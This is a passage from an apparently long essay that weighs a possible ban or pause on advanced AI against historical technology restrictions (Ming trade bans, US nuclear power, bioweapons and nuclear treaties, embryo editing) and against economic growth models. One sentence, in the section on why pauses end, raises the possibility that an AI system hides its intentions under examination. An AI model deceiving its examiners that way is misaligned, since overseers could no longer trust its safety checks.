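When the dynasty ended the voyages, it stopped paying for a government programme rather than banning a technology. The fleets displayed the emperor's power and brought back envoys with tribute, but they were expensive. Court eunuchs ran them, and rival civil officials opposed them. The dynasty also needed money to defend its northern border, where the Mongols captured an emperor in 1449.

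The first Ming emperor banned private overseas trade in 1371, before the fleets first sailed. His successors enforced the ban with varying severity until 1567, when the court began to license merchants to sail from a port in Fujian province. In the meantime, the government controlled lawful foreign trade through tribute missions, and many merchants turned to smuggling. By the 1550s, large pirate bands were raiding the coast. Officials called them Japanese, but many of their members were Chinese.

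China did not stagnate during these two centuries. Its population and internal trade grew, and after 1567 its merchants sold silk and porcelain for silver from Japan and Spanish America. The ban on trade and the loss of shipbuilding skill may have left China weaker at sea, but Britain defeated it in the First Opium War only in 1842, when another dynasty ruled China and had its own maritime policies. Many other things that happened in the four centuries after Zheng He's last voyage could explain the defeat.

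### Why rulers block innovation

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson offered a general model of such decisions in "Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective" (2006). In the model, a ruler who taxes the economy decides whether to allow an innovation that would raise output, and therefore tax revenue, but erode the advantages that make the ruler hard to replace. They call this erosion the political replacement effect.

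A simplified example with invented numbers shows how it works. A ruler collects 100 if he stays in power and nothing if he loses it, and an innovation would raise the 100 to 120. Consider three rulers:

| Ruler's position | Chance of losing power without the innovation | Chance with it | Expected revenue without it | Expected revenue with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0% | 0% | 100 | 120 |
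| Strong but vulnerable | 10% | 40% | 90 | 72 |
| Facing strong competition | 50% | 55% | 50 | 54 |

Only the ruler in the middle row has a reason to block the innovation. The secure ruler risks nothing by allowing it, and the ruler with strong competitors may well lose power whatever he does, so blocking it does little to protect him. A foreign threat also makes blocking less attractive, because a ruler whose country falls behind may lose everything to an invader.

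Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why Britain and Germany industrialised in the nineteenth century while the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary held industry back. Russia's rulers feared that railways and factory workers might undermine the old order. After losing the Crimean War in 1856, they began building railways on a large scale, and they abolished serfdom in 1861.

Japan fits the model fairly well. When the shogunate took control of the Nagahama workshops in 1607, the heir of the previous ruling family still held Osaka castle. After a century of security, the shogunate let gunsmiths take private orders, at Kunitomo in 1731 and at Sakai in 1746. It allowed the lords to rearm only when it faced a foreign threat, and the revolt that followed showed its original fear had been reasonable. China's trade ban also began under a new dynasty, which still had enemies along the coast.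 The end of the treasure fleets fits the model poorly, since the fleets belonged to the emperor and do not seem to have threatened his rule.

The Tokugawa, the Ottoman sultans and the Ming emperors all held power before they restricted a technology. They imposed the restrictions, or are supposed to have done so, to protect their position or income, whereas the ban in *Dune* helps create new elites such as the Spacing Guild. A restriction can help an elite last longer, as it probably did in Japan. But none of these cases is an example of a society that could remove its rulers, adopted a ban and then lost that ability.

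The source of a ban therefore matters. The proposals of 2026 come mostly from campaigners and from legislators who do not control the government, unlike a shogun disarming his rivals. Under the model, a ban would be much more suspect if a government or a few dominant companies began to support it because newcomers threatened them. The model also suggests that rulers who expect AI to strengthen them will want to use it, as the sultans used guns, and may try to forbid it only to others.

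### Do regions that block change fare badly?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote on his blog Overcoming Bias in 2026 that people who feared big changes have often managed to block them in some large region for a time, and that this has on average gone "quite badly for those regions". He accepts that each change probably carries some risk of huge losses. But the earlier changes did too, and he would resist a particular change only if he had concrete reasons to think it unusually bad.

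Hanson's post names no regions, so nobody can check the average. In the comments, a reader asked which changes had been blocked indefinitely, and the one example in reply was nuclear energy, which many countries still use. A proper test would need a list of blocked changes chosen without regard to how they turned out. People rarely cite the Paris scribes, because a 20-year delay left little to remember, but they remember Japan's guns because American warships exposed the country's weakness.

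Another commenter pointed out that opponents who are right about a danger often stop the change, so the changes that go ahead look better on average than the ones people proposed. Hanson's category is also much wider than technology. If it covers all big changes, it should include the collectivisation of farming, which led to famines that killed millions in the Soviet Union and China. Countries that avoided collectivisation did far better.

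Even with a fair list, it would be hard to tell whether blocking a technology caused a country to do poorly. If insecure rulers both block innovations and govern badly in other ways, their countries will do poorly whether or not the block itself does much harm. The Ottoman Empire already had low wages when printing arrived, which meant fewer buyers for books. Separating these effects would require comparing regions with similar governments and incomes that made different decisions about the same technology.

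Hanson's generalisation is strongest for technologies that raise output across the whole economy. Russia and Austria-Hungary fell behind while they restrained railways and factories, and the loss is easier to see there than in Tokugawa gunmaking. Advanced AI would probably resemble railways more than muskets in this respect, so the possible loss from a ban is larger than the Japanese case suggests. But neither empire stagnated. Both kept growing and were industrialising by the end of the century.

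Hanson also says that no committee has blocked a change until it judged the change good and then allowed it. In his account, past blocks were indefinite, and outside forces ended some of them. This is a better argument against a conditional ban, such as one that lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. The Ottoman and Ming cases only partly support him. The sultan approved Müteferrika's press after reading a short treatise on the benefits of printing, and the Ming court reopened private trade without a foreign conquest. Governments can reverse themselves, but these two took about two centuries or more.

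### A ban that leaves no rivals

Another commenter on Hanson's post objected that his evidence comes from regional blocks, where other regions kept using the technology and showed roughly what the blocked region was missing. Under a global pause, no country would be using the technology.

A country that blocks a technology alone can lose what the technology would have produced and become weaker than countries that use it. In the Japanese case, most of the harm came from this weakness. A global ban on advanced AI that held would remove this danger, since no country could use AI-designed weapons to dictate terms to the rest. Judging a global ban by the historical record would therefore overstate some of its harms. Every country would still lose the medicines, inventions and income that the technology would have produced.

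Rivals also help to end bad restrictions. American ships forced the shogunate to rearm, and defeat in the Crimea pushed Russia towards railways. Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that because China was politically united, one court's decision stopped the Ming fleets' voyages across the whole country. In divided Europe, Columbus could take his plan to several patrons until Spain's king and queen agreed to pay for it. A global AI ban would put the whole world closer to China's position, at least for this one technology.

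Without rivals, the harm from a mistaken ban would therefore probably be harder to see and slower to correct. National statistics would show if growth fell to zero, but not how much of the fall the ban had caused. Supporters could blame ageing populations or a shortage of new ideas, and there would be no country with advanced AI whose growth could disprove their claim. The Ottomans could import printed books and see what a press could do, but nobody has yet seen a superintelligence at work, so people living under a ban would have to guess what they had given up.

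Pressure from inside could still end the ban. Smuggling and piracy helped persuade the Ming court that its policy was failing, and voters today, unlike Ming merchants, can remove a government. Anyone who secretly broke the ban would also become a rival, with the same advantage that outsiders have under a regional ban.

Under a global ban on advanced AI, countries and companies would still compete in medicine, energy, weapons and whatever software remained legal. Gun design stagnated in Japan because the shogunate faced no armed rival, but the great powers would still be rivals under an AI ban.

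## Technologies restricted since 1945

Since 1945, legislatures, regulators and treaty conferences have restricted several technologies because people feared the consequences. This motive is closer than a shogun's to that of today's AI campaigners. Jeffrey Heninger makes the main argument from these cases in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023). He holds that regulation can stop one field for about fifty years while the rest of society carries on, and he thinks a long halt to AI could well go the same way.

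Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023. That person might have guessed that a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state was coming. Instead, Heninger writes, regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomical, while other industries kept growing and inventing. He thinks Alexander, Belrose and Barnett make the same mistake when they assume that only a drastic event could stop something as important as AI. He agrees with Alexander that engineered organisms and decaying institutions are real problems, but he doesn't believe they bring the chance of death or dystopia within a century close to 50%.

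### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast that reactors would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% in most years since the late 1980s. In 1972 the AEC had expected between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. Gielecki and Hewlett, in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (1994), put the actual figure at 99.

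But the country never gave up the technology. Utilities stopped ordering new plants but finished many of those already ordered. Reactors supplied only about 13% of electricity in 1979, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power in the Coming Decades* (1979), and the number of working reactors rose from 39 in 1973 to 111 in 1991. Operators also learned to get more from their plants. The average reactor produced 57% of its maximum possible output in 1987 and 91% in 2025. If a freeze on new AI models left the old ones in use, people might similarly keep finding better uses for them for years.

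Growth elsewhere continued. Between 1978 and 2023, American output per person more than doubled after inflation, growing a little under 2% a year. The missing reactors could not have changed that figure much. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), also by Heninger, calculates the possible savings by assuming that under better rules nuclear power would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so replacing coal for a fifth of that would save $16 billion, less than 0.1% of national output. Replacing natural gas would save almost nothing.

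The loss of life is much larger. By the same estimate, generating that fifth from coal instead of uranium causes about 20,000 extra deaths a year from air pollution. A restriction can therefore do great harm without causing anything like stagnation, and national growth figures are a poor way to detect it.

Substitutes also limited the economic cost. Gas rose from 24% of American electricity in 2010 to 40% in 2022. According to OK Energy Today's *Wind/solar generated 17% of US electricity in 2025* (2026), wind and large solar plants together supplied 17% in 2025, about the same share as nuclear.

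Heninger blames regulation for the halt. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, partly because the rules changed during construction. But orders collapsed before most of this happened. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (Davis, 2019) quotes the AEC's last report on the industry, from 1974, which says that demand for electricity had fallen and inflation had made it hard for utilities to raise money. By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Heninger holds responsible for the tightening rules, did not open until 1975, and the accident at Three Mile Island came in 1979. Ifri, a French research institute, also attributes the American halt to basic economics as well as politics.

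Economics can't fully explain the halt either, since South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, and France came to generate 70% of its electricity from them. Weak demand probably started the halt, and expensive rules then helped prolong it. The halt would not have surprised every expert in 1978. *Economic and environmental implications of a U.S. nuclear moratorium, 1985–2010*, a 1976 study from the Institute for Energy Analysis, had already examined what would happen if the country started no new reactors after 1980.

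This history makes nuclear power a weaker precedent for AI than Heninger suggests. An AI ban would have to restrain an industry whose customers and investors want more, whereas nuclear regulators were restraining one whose customers had already begun to cancel orders.

Demand for electricity is rising again, partly because of AI. AI companies have looked to nuclear energy for an extra 5 to 50 gigawatts by 2028, according to Guerra and Khlaaf, and in May 2025 President Trump set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. The owners of two closed plants, Palisades in Michigan and the former Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, plan to restart reactors. So far these are mostly plans. The newest reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2024, and in mid-2026 no American reactor close to the size of Vogtle's was under construction, according to Texas 2036's *Texas’ Reliable Nuclear Power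 Generation, 2000-2025*. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. nuclear industry* gives a baseline projection for 2050 that is almost exactly today's capacity.

A long halt may also make a technology harder to restart. Korzekwa (2023) points out in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that nuclear reactors got cheaper with every doubling of capacity until about 1970. When construction slowed, so did the learning that had lowered costs. Heninger notes that an experimental molten-salt reactor in China, which produces 2 megawatts of heat, follows a 7-megawatt design that ran at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in the 1960s. The result was something like stagnation, but within one field.

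The predictions about elites were no more accurate than the forecasts of electricity supply. In 1961 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a World Authority with irresistible military power to prevent nuclear war, and no such body exists. Opponents of nuclear power expected the technology itself to create an elite. In 1977 the activist Jerry Mander argued that anyone who accepts nuclear plants must "also accept a techno-scientific-industrial-military elite". Commonweal still quotes that line with approval. France has relied on reactors for decades, and its voters still change their governments.

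### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not ban particular organisms or techniques. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. This allowed medicine and the biotechnology industry to keep growing under the convention.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it. After signing, the Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug producer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, but in 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

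Heninger grants that the Soviet programme is a problem for his example. No state today openly has biological weapons, and the taboo against them is strong, but the Soviet Union, one of the convention's leading sponsors, secretly violated the convention for almost twenty years. Other governments suspected this but could not prove it.

The Soviet leaders gained little from violating the convention, and their state collapsed without having used the weapons in war. An arsenal that a government denies having cannot deter anyone, and a disease released on an enemy may spread to the attacker's own people. Neither limit applies to advanced AI. A secret laboratory could use it every day to design products, break codes or plan a campaign, without revealing why the laboratory's owners were doing so well. Secretly violating an AI ban would therefore benefit the violators more, and do more to create an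 elite, than secretly violating the convention did.

A ban based on purpose would also be harder to apply. If the danger is a superintelligent system that nobody can control, its builders' good intentions don't protect anyone, so the law has to forbid the system even for peaceful uses.

### Nuclear weapons

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the five promise to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline. They have made large cuts since the Cold War, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

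The restriction has held better than many people expected in the 1960s. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five, plus India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned. The treaty was only one reason. Another was that several of these states were American allies and could rely on American nuclear weapons.

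Heninger draws a different lesson from the spread of nuclear weapons, which is that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing others from copying it. By his count, only the United States and France developed the bomb independently, and the other nuclear states had help or stole secrets. Even France is doubtful, since some of its physicists had worked on the Allied wartime project in Canada.

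Of the cases in this section, the treaty most resembles an AI ban with a national-security exemption, and the privileges it gives the five nuclear-weapon states have proved very durable. It first ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. No amendment can pass without the consent of all five states, so a country that resents the arrangement can't vote to end those privileges, though it can leave the treaty at great risk.

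This is a kind of lock-in, but it falls well short of elite control. The five recognized nuclear states do not govern the treaty's other members. The United States lost a war in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost one in Afghanistan, both to opponents without nuclear weapons, and Germany and Japan grew rich without them. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country but are no use for administering it, and they add nothing to their owner's economic output. If a few governments alone held advanced AI, it might give them economic growth and a tireless police force as well as better weapons, so the treaty's mild consequences offer little reassurance about that case.

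### Cloned and edited people

Many countries banned the cloning of human beings after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. There has been no credible report of a cloned child since. Heninger adds that no army has cloned its best soldiers, though armies lose little by this, because a clone takes as long to grow up as anyone else.

Editing embryos' genes in ways the child can pass on is a better test because at least one scientist has done it. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Since 2015, the US Congress has put a clause in its yearly budget laws that stops the drug regulator from considering any such treatment. The clause expires with each budget, but it works as a ban because Congress keeps renewing it.

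Research on other kinds of gene editing has flourished. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits a patient's own blood cells. The patient's children do not inherit the edits. Lawmakers could permit this kind of editing and forbid the heritable kind because the biological line between them is fairly clear. The line between narrow and general AI systems is much less clear.

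The ban on edited embryos is under pressure. In 2025, American start-ups were raising money to develop the technique, while three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. If these laws last, they will support Heninger's view that societies can forbid a technology without a police state. But they bear on the argument about stagnation too, because they restrict one of the main routes to genetic enhancement, Alexander's alternative to AI.

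### Why some pauses end

Barnett notes that some moratoria end soon while others become lasting bans. His examples of short ones are the 1974 pause in research on recombinant DNA (genes spliced from different organisms), a 2013 halt to some genetic screening in the United States, and a 2014 pause in experiments that make viruses more dangerous. His examples of lasting bans are those on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and the editing of embryos. In 2023 he thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that governments would restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date, delaying its spread by more than ten years.

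Some cases do not fit his division neatly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and that October exploded the largest bomb ever made. The 1963 treaty that followed left underground testing legal, and American laboratories used such tests to keep improving their warheads. France and China did not sign, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The short American pause on dangerous virus research ended in 2017, but President Trump ordered another in 2025.

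Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium is Barnett's best example of a short pause that became a ban. Days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Angela Merkel's government shut down the country's oldest reactors for three months. Before the three months ended, it decided to close every reactor by 2022, and the last ones shut in April 2023. According to AI Impacts, closing half of the reactors added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused about 1,100 deaths a year through extra air pollution.

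But an earlier German government of Social Democrats and Greens had already decided on a slow phase-out. Merkel had overturned that decision only in 2010, and the moratorium in effect restored it. Pauses may be most likely to become permanent where a large political movement already wanted a ban.

Researchers themselves, by contrast, called for the pause on recombinant DNA experiments. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked other scientists to postpone certain experiments until a conference could discuss the risks. At that conference, held in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, the participants agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more hazardous experiments. They could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, and they were eager to resume their research. By 1982 patients were using insulin made by modified bacteria.

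Most of the lasting bans lack a test of this kind. No experiment can settle a moral objection to cloning, for example. The bans also impose relatively little hardship on the people who would have to lift them, since generals could test bombs underground and parents at risk of passing on a disease can usually have their embryos screened instead.

An AI pause would share features with both groups. Companies and investors would push hard to end it, as the biologists did. But Barnett doubts that anyone could show a new system to be safe, because it might hide its intentions even under close examination. If the law requires such proof, the pause could last for decades. The Future of Life Institute's demand for a broad scientific consensus has the same weakness. A pause is less likely to last indefinitely if it sets a test that engineers can pass, or if it lapses unless a legislature votes to renew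 it. However, the American budget clause on embryos shows that renewal votes can't be relied on to end a restriction.

Even long bans can be reversed. In 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law phasing out nuclear power. That reversal took 22 years, whereas Ottoman printers and Ming merchants waited two centuries or more.

### How far the cases apply to AI

Everyone in this debate chose their examples by hand. Readers of Heninger's post complained that he listed technologies that governments had stopped and left out those they had failed to stop, many of which people could pursue cheaply and unnoticed. Maas suspects the opposite bias, because historians remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, while a shelved plan may appear only in a footnote. His list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and a Soviet forerunner of the internet.

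Both may be right, and neither list gives a success rate. Maas's survey had about 160 candidate cases, many of which he said needed much more analysis. *Paths Untaken* includes among them a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, but village gun registers contradict the claim that there was such a ban. Maas acknowledges that in other cases officials dropped a project because they thought it would not work or would cost too much.

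It is also unclear how tempting the restricted technologies were to anyone able to build them. Korzekwa gives two more examples from the AI Impacts project. Cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. In both cases the benefits would have gone to the public, and no company could have kept much of the money. He calls this the biggest reason to doubt that societies resisted a temptation. AI developers can charge for what they make, so they are more tempted to build it.

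Maas reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. States and companies have tended to abandon technologies that took a long time to build, earned nothing during development, belonged to a single institution or disgusted the public. He thinks these features are absent or weaker in AI, which makes restraint less likely. AI companies, for example, sell each generation of systems while they work on the next.

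Heninger's point about invention and copying only partly supports his case. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a ban would aim to prevent its invention, which is easier than preventing copying. But its likely ingredients, such as the chips, the published methods and many capable models, have already spread around the world. Inspectors may also struggle to tell a data centre that trains a forbidden model from one that updates a search engine, whereas they can recognise a reactor from its foundations. Heninger replies that very few companies make the most advanced chips, and that algorithms would improve more slowly once money and talent had left the field.

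A ban on AI may also have to work better than these restrictions did. Korzekwa notes that the risk from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, so a law that prevents nine plants out of ten removes most of the risk. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, stopping nine projects out of ten would not be enough. The historical record therefore supports Heninger more on whether restriction is compatible with ordinary life than on whether an AI ban would succeed.

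Heninger's argument is weaker on what society would lose. Nuclear power was one way to make electricity, and others replaced it. Advanced AI might do research in medicine, energy and every other field at once, in which case the lost growth could be far greater than $16 billion a year. The cost of the forgone reactors is no guide to how much greater, because that depends on how much of future growth would come from AI. Heninger answers that people always overrate the technology around them, as someone in Detroit in 1950 would have overrated cars, and that the information sector makes up only 5.5% of the American economy. But that percentage measures what the sector produces now, not what AI might add to all the others.

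Finally, these restrictions are recent. Heninger says that most of his evidence comes from pauses of about fifty years, which is useful for judging a pause of a hundred years but much less useful for a thousand. If a ban lowered annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point, output would be about 5% lower after fifty years, and economists could easily miss the loss among wars, recessions and ageing populations. After a thousand years, output would be 63% lower, though even that would be slower growth rather than stagnation.

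## Growth models: an economy without advanced AI

How much a ban would reduce growth depends on where growth comes from. Most economists think that in countries already using the best available technology, it comes from new ideas, and they have built simple models on that premise. These models can show under what conditions growth would fade without advanced AI and how much of the decline the ban would have caused, though they can't predict the economy of 2126.

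### How ideas produce growth

A tractor can work only one field at a time, but every farmer in the world can use the idea of a tractor at once. A country can therefore keep getting richer by adding ideas, long after adding more machines per worker has stopped helping much. Economists write A for productivity, meaning how much people can produce with the ideas discovered so far. In the simplest models, income per person rises in step with A, and a single equation governs it:

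growth rate of A = θ × S × A^(−β)

S is research effort, roughly the number of people looking for new ideas. θ is a constant that sets how much they find. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers would raise productivity by the same percentage every year. If β is 3, every doubling of A divides the percentage gain from each researcher by eight.

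When β is above zero, productivity growth stays constant only if research effort (S) rises fast enough to cancel the growing difficulty. In the long run, productivity (A) grows at the growth rate of S divided by β. If β is 3, research effort must grow by 3% a year, doubling every 23 years, to keep productivity growing by 1% a year.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues took the growth rate of some outcome in each field, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, and divided it by the effective number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

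The best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of chip density about every two years. Chipmakers have kept up that pace, but doing so now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per researcher has fallen to about a fortieth of its earlier level. Bloom and his co-authors also found declines in farming, in medicine and within individual firms.

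These figures give an estimate of β, because research productivity falls β times as fast as A rises. In the whole economy, research productivity has fallen by about 5% a year while productivity grew by a little over 1.5%, so β is about 3. In chips, it has fallen by about 7% a year while density grew by 35%, so β is only about 0.2. For the same amount of progress, research productivity has fallen much less in computing than in the whole economy. This is one reason to expect a lot from machines that run on chips.

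Some readers accept the paper's measurements but doubt its interpretation. One question, raised in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* comment on the paper, is why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. If every year added the same amount, say 1% of today's income, people would be twice as rich after a century even though the growth rate had halved. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares science to a car that needs more and more fuel to hold its speed, perhaps because the road is getting steeper, but perhaps also because the engine needs repair. If the trouble lies in how universities and funding agencies work, governments could fix some of it without AI.

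Past growth also relied on changes that can't go on forever. In *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Leopold Aschenbrenner highlights a calculation by Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and a co-author of the Bloom study. American income per person has grown by 2% a year since the 1950s, and Jones attributes about 1.7 points of that to temporary sources. For example, people spent more years at school, and a larger share of workers went into research, but that share can't rise past 100%. Only about 0.3 points came from population growth, the one source that could in principle continue.

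### When the number of researchers shrinks

Even that source of growth may run out. Women in rich countries have fewer than two children on average, too few to keep a population constant without immigration. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) cites United Nations figures of 1.8 for the United States, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy and Spain, and asks what happens in the standard growth models if the world's population shrinks.

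In the outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet, living standards stop growing while the population dwindles. If income growth starts at 1% a year and the population falls by 1% a year, income levels off at 2.7 times today's level in the older models, where ideas do not get harder to find. If ideas get harder to find to the degree that Bloom and colleagues measured, income levels off only 60% to 90% above today's level.

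The figures below use the equation above to compare a shrinking research force with a constant or growing one. They are illustrative calculations, not published estimates, and assume that β is 3, that productivity starts at 1 and that it initially grows by 1% a year.

| Research effort | Productivity after 100 years | Productivity after 1,000 years | Annual growth after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
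| Grows 1% a year | 1.83 | 40 | 0.44% |
| Stays constant | 1.59 | 3.14 | 0.25% |
| Falls 1% a year | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.13% |

With constant research effort, productivity (today = 1) equals the cube root of 1 + 0.03t after t years, so it reaches about 1.59 after a century and 3.14 after a millennium. If effort instead falls by 1% a year, productivity never passes 1.59, because a research force shrinking at that rate does only as much work over all future time as today's researchers would do in 100 years.

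Only the bottom row shows full stagnation. In the middle row growth never stops, but after 1,000 years it has fallen to 0.03% a year, and few people living then would notice that the economy was growing. But for the first century all three rows show slower growth, and the income gap between the best and worst rows is smaller than the gap between many neighbouring countries today.

In a second version of Jones's model, parents choose how many children to have, and they ignore the benefit that everyone else gets from their children's ideas. A government could correct this by subsidising families. But if it waits too long, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet, because so few people remain, relative to the stock of knowledge, that extra researchers add almost nothing. With his numbers, it becomes too late when productivity growth drops below about 0.1% a year. In the bottom row of the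 table, growth reaches that level after about 118 years.

Jones says plainly that this is not a forecast. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would keep growing until the 2080s, and Jones lists several ways his result could fail, including that AI could produce enough ideas to make up for the missing people. His model therefore supports part of Alexander's grim forecast, but in the model growth fades because people have few children. A ban would rule out one possible remedy, though growth would fade just as surely if engineers tried to build advanced AI and failed.

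### AI as extra research effort

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats AI as the latest stage of automation, which began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine. In the simplest model they discuss, long-run growth equals g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of tasks that machines do. If g is 1%, growth is 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks, 3% when they do two-thirds and 10% when they do nine-tenths. This doesn't fit history, because machines have been taking over tasks for 200 years, yet growth stayed roughly steady in the twentieth century.

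Aghion and his co-authors explain the steadiness by assuming that tasks depend on one another. Cheap machine-made parts don't help much if someone still has to assemble them by hand. As automated goods get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on what machines can't do, so the tasks that improve most slowly hold back the whole economy. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now called cost disease, in the 1960s.

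One of their examples supports the case made by critics of a ban. In it, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, and nothing else about technology improves. The economy grows steadily, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income even when almost everything is automated. A law that stopped further automation would therefore stop growth. But automation in this example includes every loom, tractor and spreadsheet. A ban on advanced AI would halt only the part of future automation that needs such systems, and nobody knows how large that part is.

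AI can also add to S by automating research. Once every suitable person has become a researcher, human research effort can't grow much faster than the population, but the number of computers can. If machines could do everything researchers do, and total research effort grew by 30% a year, a β of 3 would allow long-run growth of 10% a year. Growth would also pay for more computers, which would do more research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the models in which capital replicates itself in this way and finds that this replication typically speeds up growth and lowers workers' share of income.

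The slowest step can limit research too. AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but testing it could still require a trial that follows patients for five years. Aghion and colleagues conclude that such bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth even after AI has automated most of the work of finding ideas.

### Electricity in 1880

Campaigners for a pause often say that they favour technology and growth, with AI as the only exception. Matthew Barnett, who wrote in the 2023 debate about indefinite extension, has since argued that this position will become less credible as AI accounts for more of the economy's growth. Simple models like these predict that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise growth at least tenfold. If they are right, he argues, proposing to pause AI now is like proposing to pause electricity in 1880, a single technology on which most others came to depend.

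Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds AI training environments with the aim of automating all work. A pause would damage its business, so he has a stake in the outcome, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Stopping advanced AI could halt most progress without causing stagnation. Suppose the economy would grow by 2% a year without advanced AI and by 20% with it. AI would then account for nine-tenths of growth, but the economy would still grow by 2% a year without it, about what Americans have had since the 1950s. A ban before advanced AI exists would give up an enormous gain, but it would bring stagnation only if the 2% growth faded for other reasons. A ban imposed later could do more harm, because by then people might have stopped training scientists.

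A hypothetical ban on electric power in 1880 illustrates this. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, and American factories did not get most of the benefit until the 1920s. A ten-year pause would have delayed the later gains by perhaps ten years. A permanent ban would have left people much poorer than they became, but they would still have had steam, gaslight, railways and soon the petrol engine, in an economy that was already growing before it had electric power. The economist Robert Fogel estimated in 1964 that without railways, American output in 1890 would have been less than 5% lower, since canals and wagons could have carried most of the freight. Electricity had worse substitutes than railways did, and human researchers might be the only substitute for a machine that can do any researcher's job.

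One reader replied to Barnett that if AI stopped improving in 2027, growth would still rise above 5% a year as engineers adapted existing systems to robots. This reader expected robots to replace at least a tenth of manual labour by 2030 even under a pause. Barnett was confident that this would not happen, with or without a pause. He also pointed out that most pause proposals would restrict the supply of advanced chips, which robot developers also need, though he granted that robotics is limited more by a lack of training data than by a lack of computing power. If he is right about chips, the scope of a ban would be hard to control, and some of the narrow AI that the law permits would become slower and more expensive to build.

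Other readers objected that electricity could not have killed everyone. That is a reason to accept slower growth, but it does not affect how much growth would be lost.

### What AI has added so far

Economists have given much lower estimates than Barnett's. In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. He then multiplied that share by an average cost saving of 14.4%. On those numbers, a ban would reduce growth by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

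Acemoglu's figure is now out of date. He took the cost savings from experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, and he left out any effect on scientific discovery. In *What AI means for growth and jobs*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel reject the view that AI will have only moderate effects, partly because it can automate the production of ideas as well as goods. Aghion and Bunel had earlier put other readings of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year. Their middle estimate, 0.68, is about ten times his.

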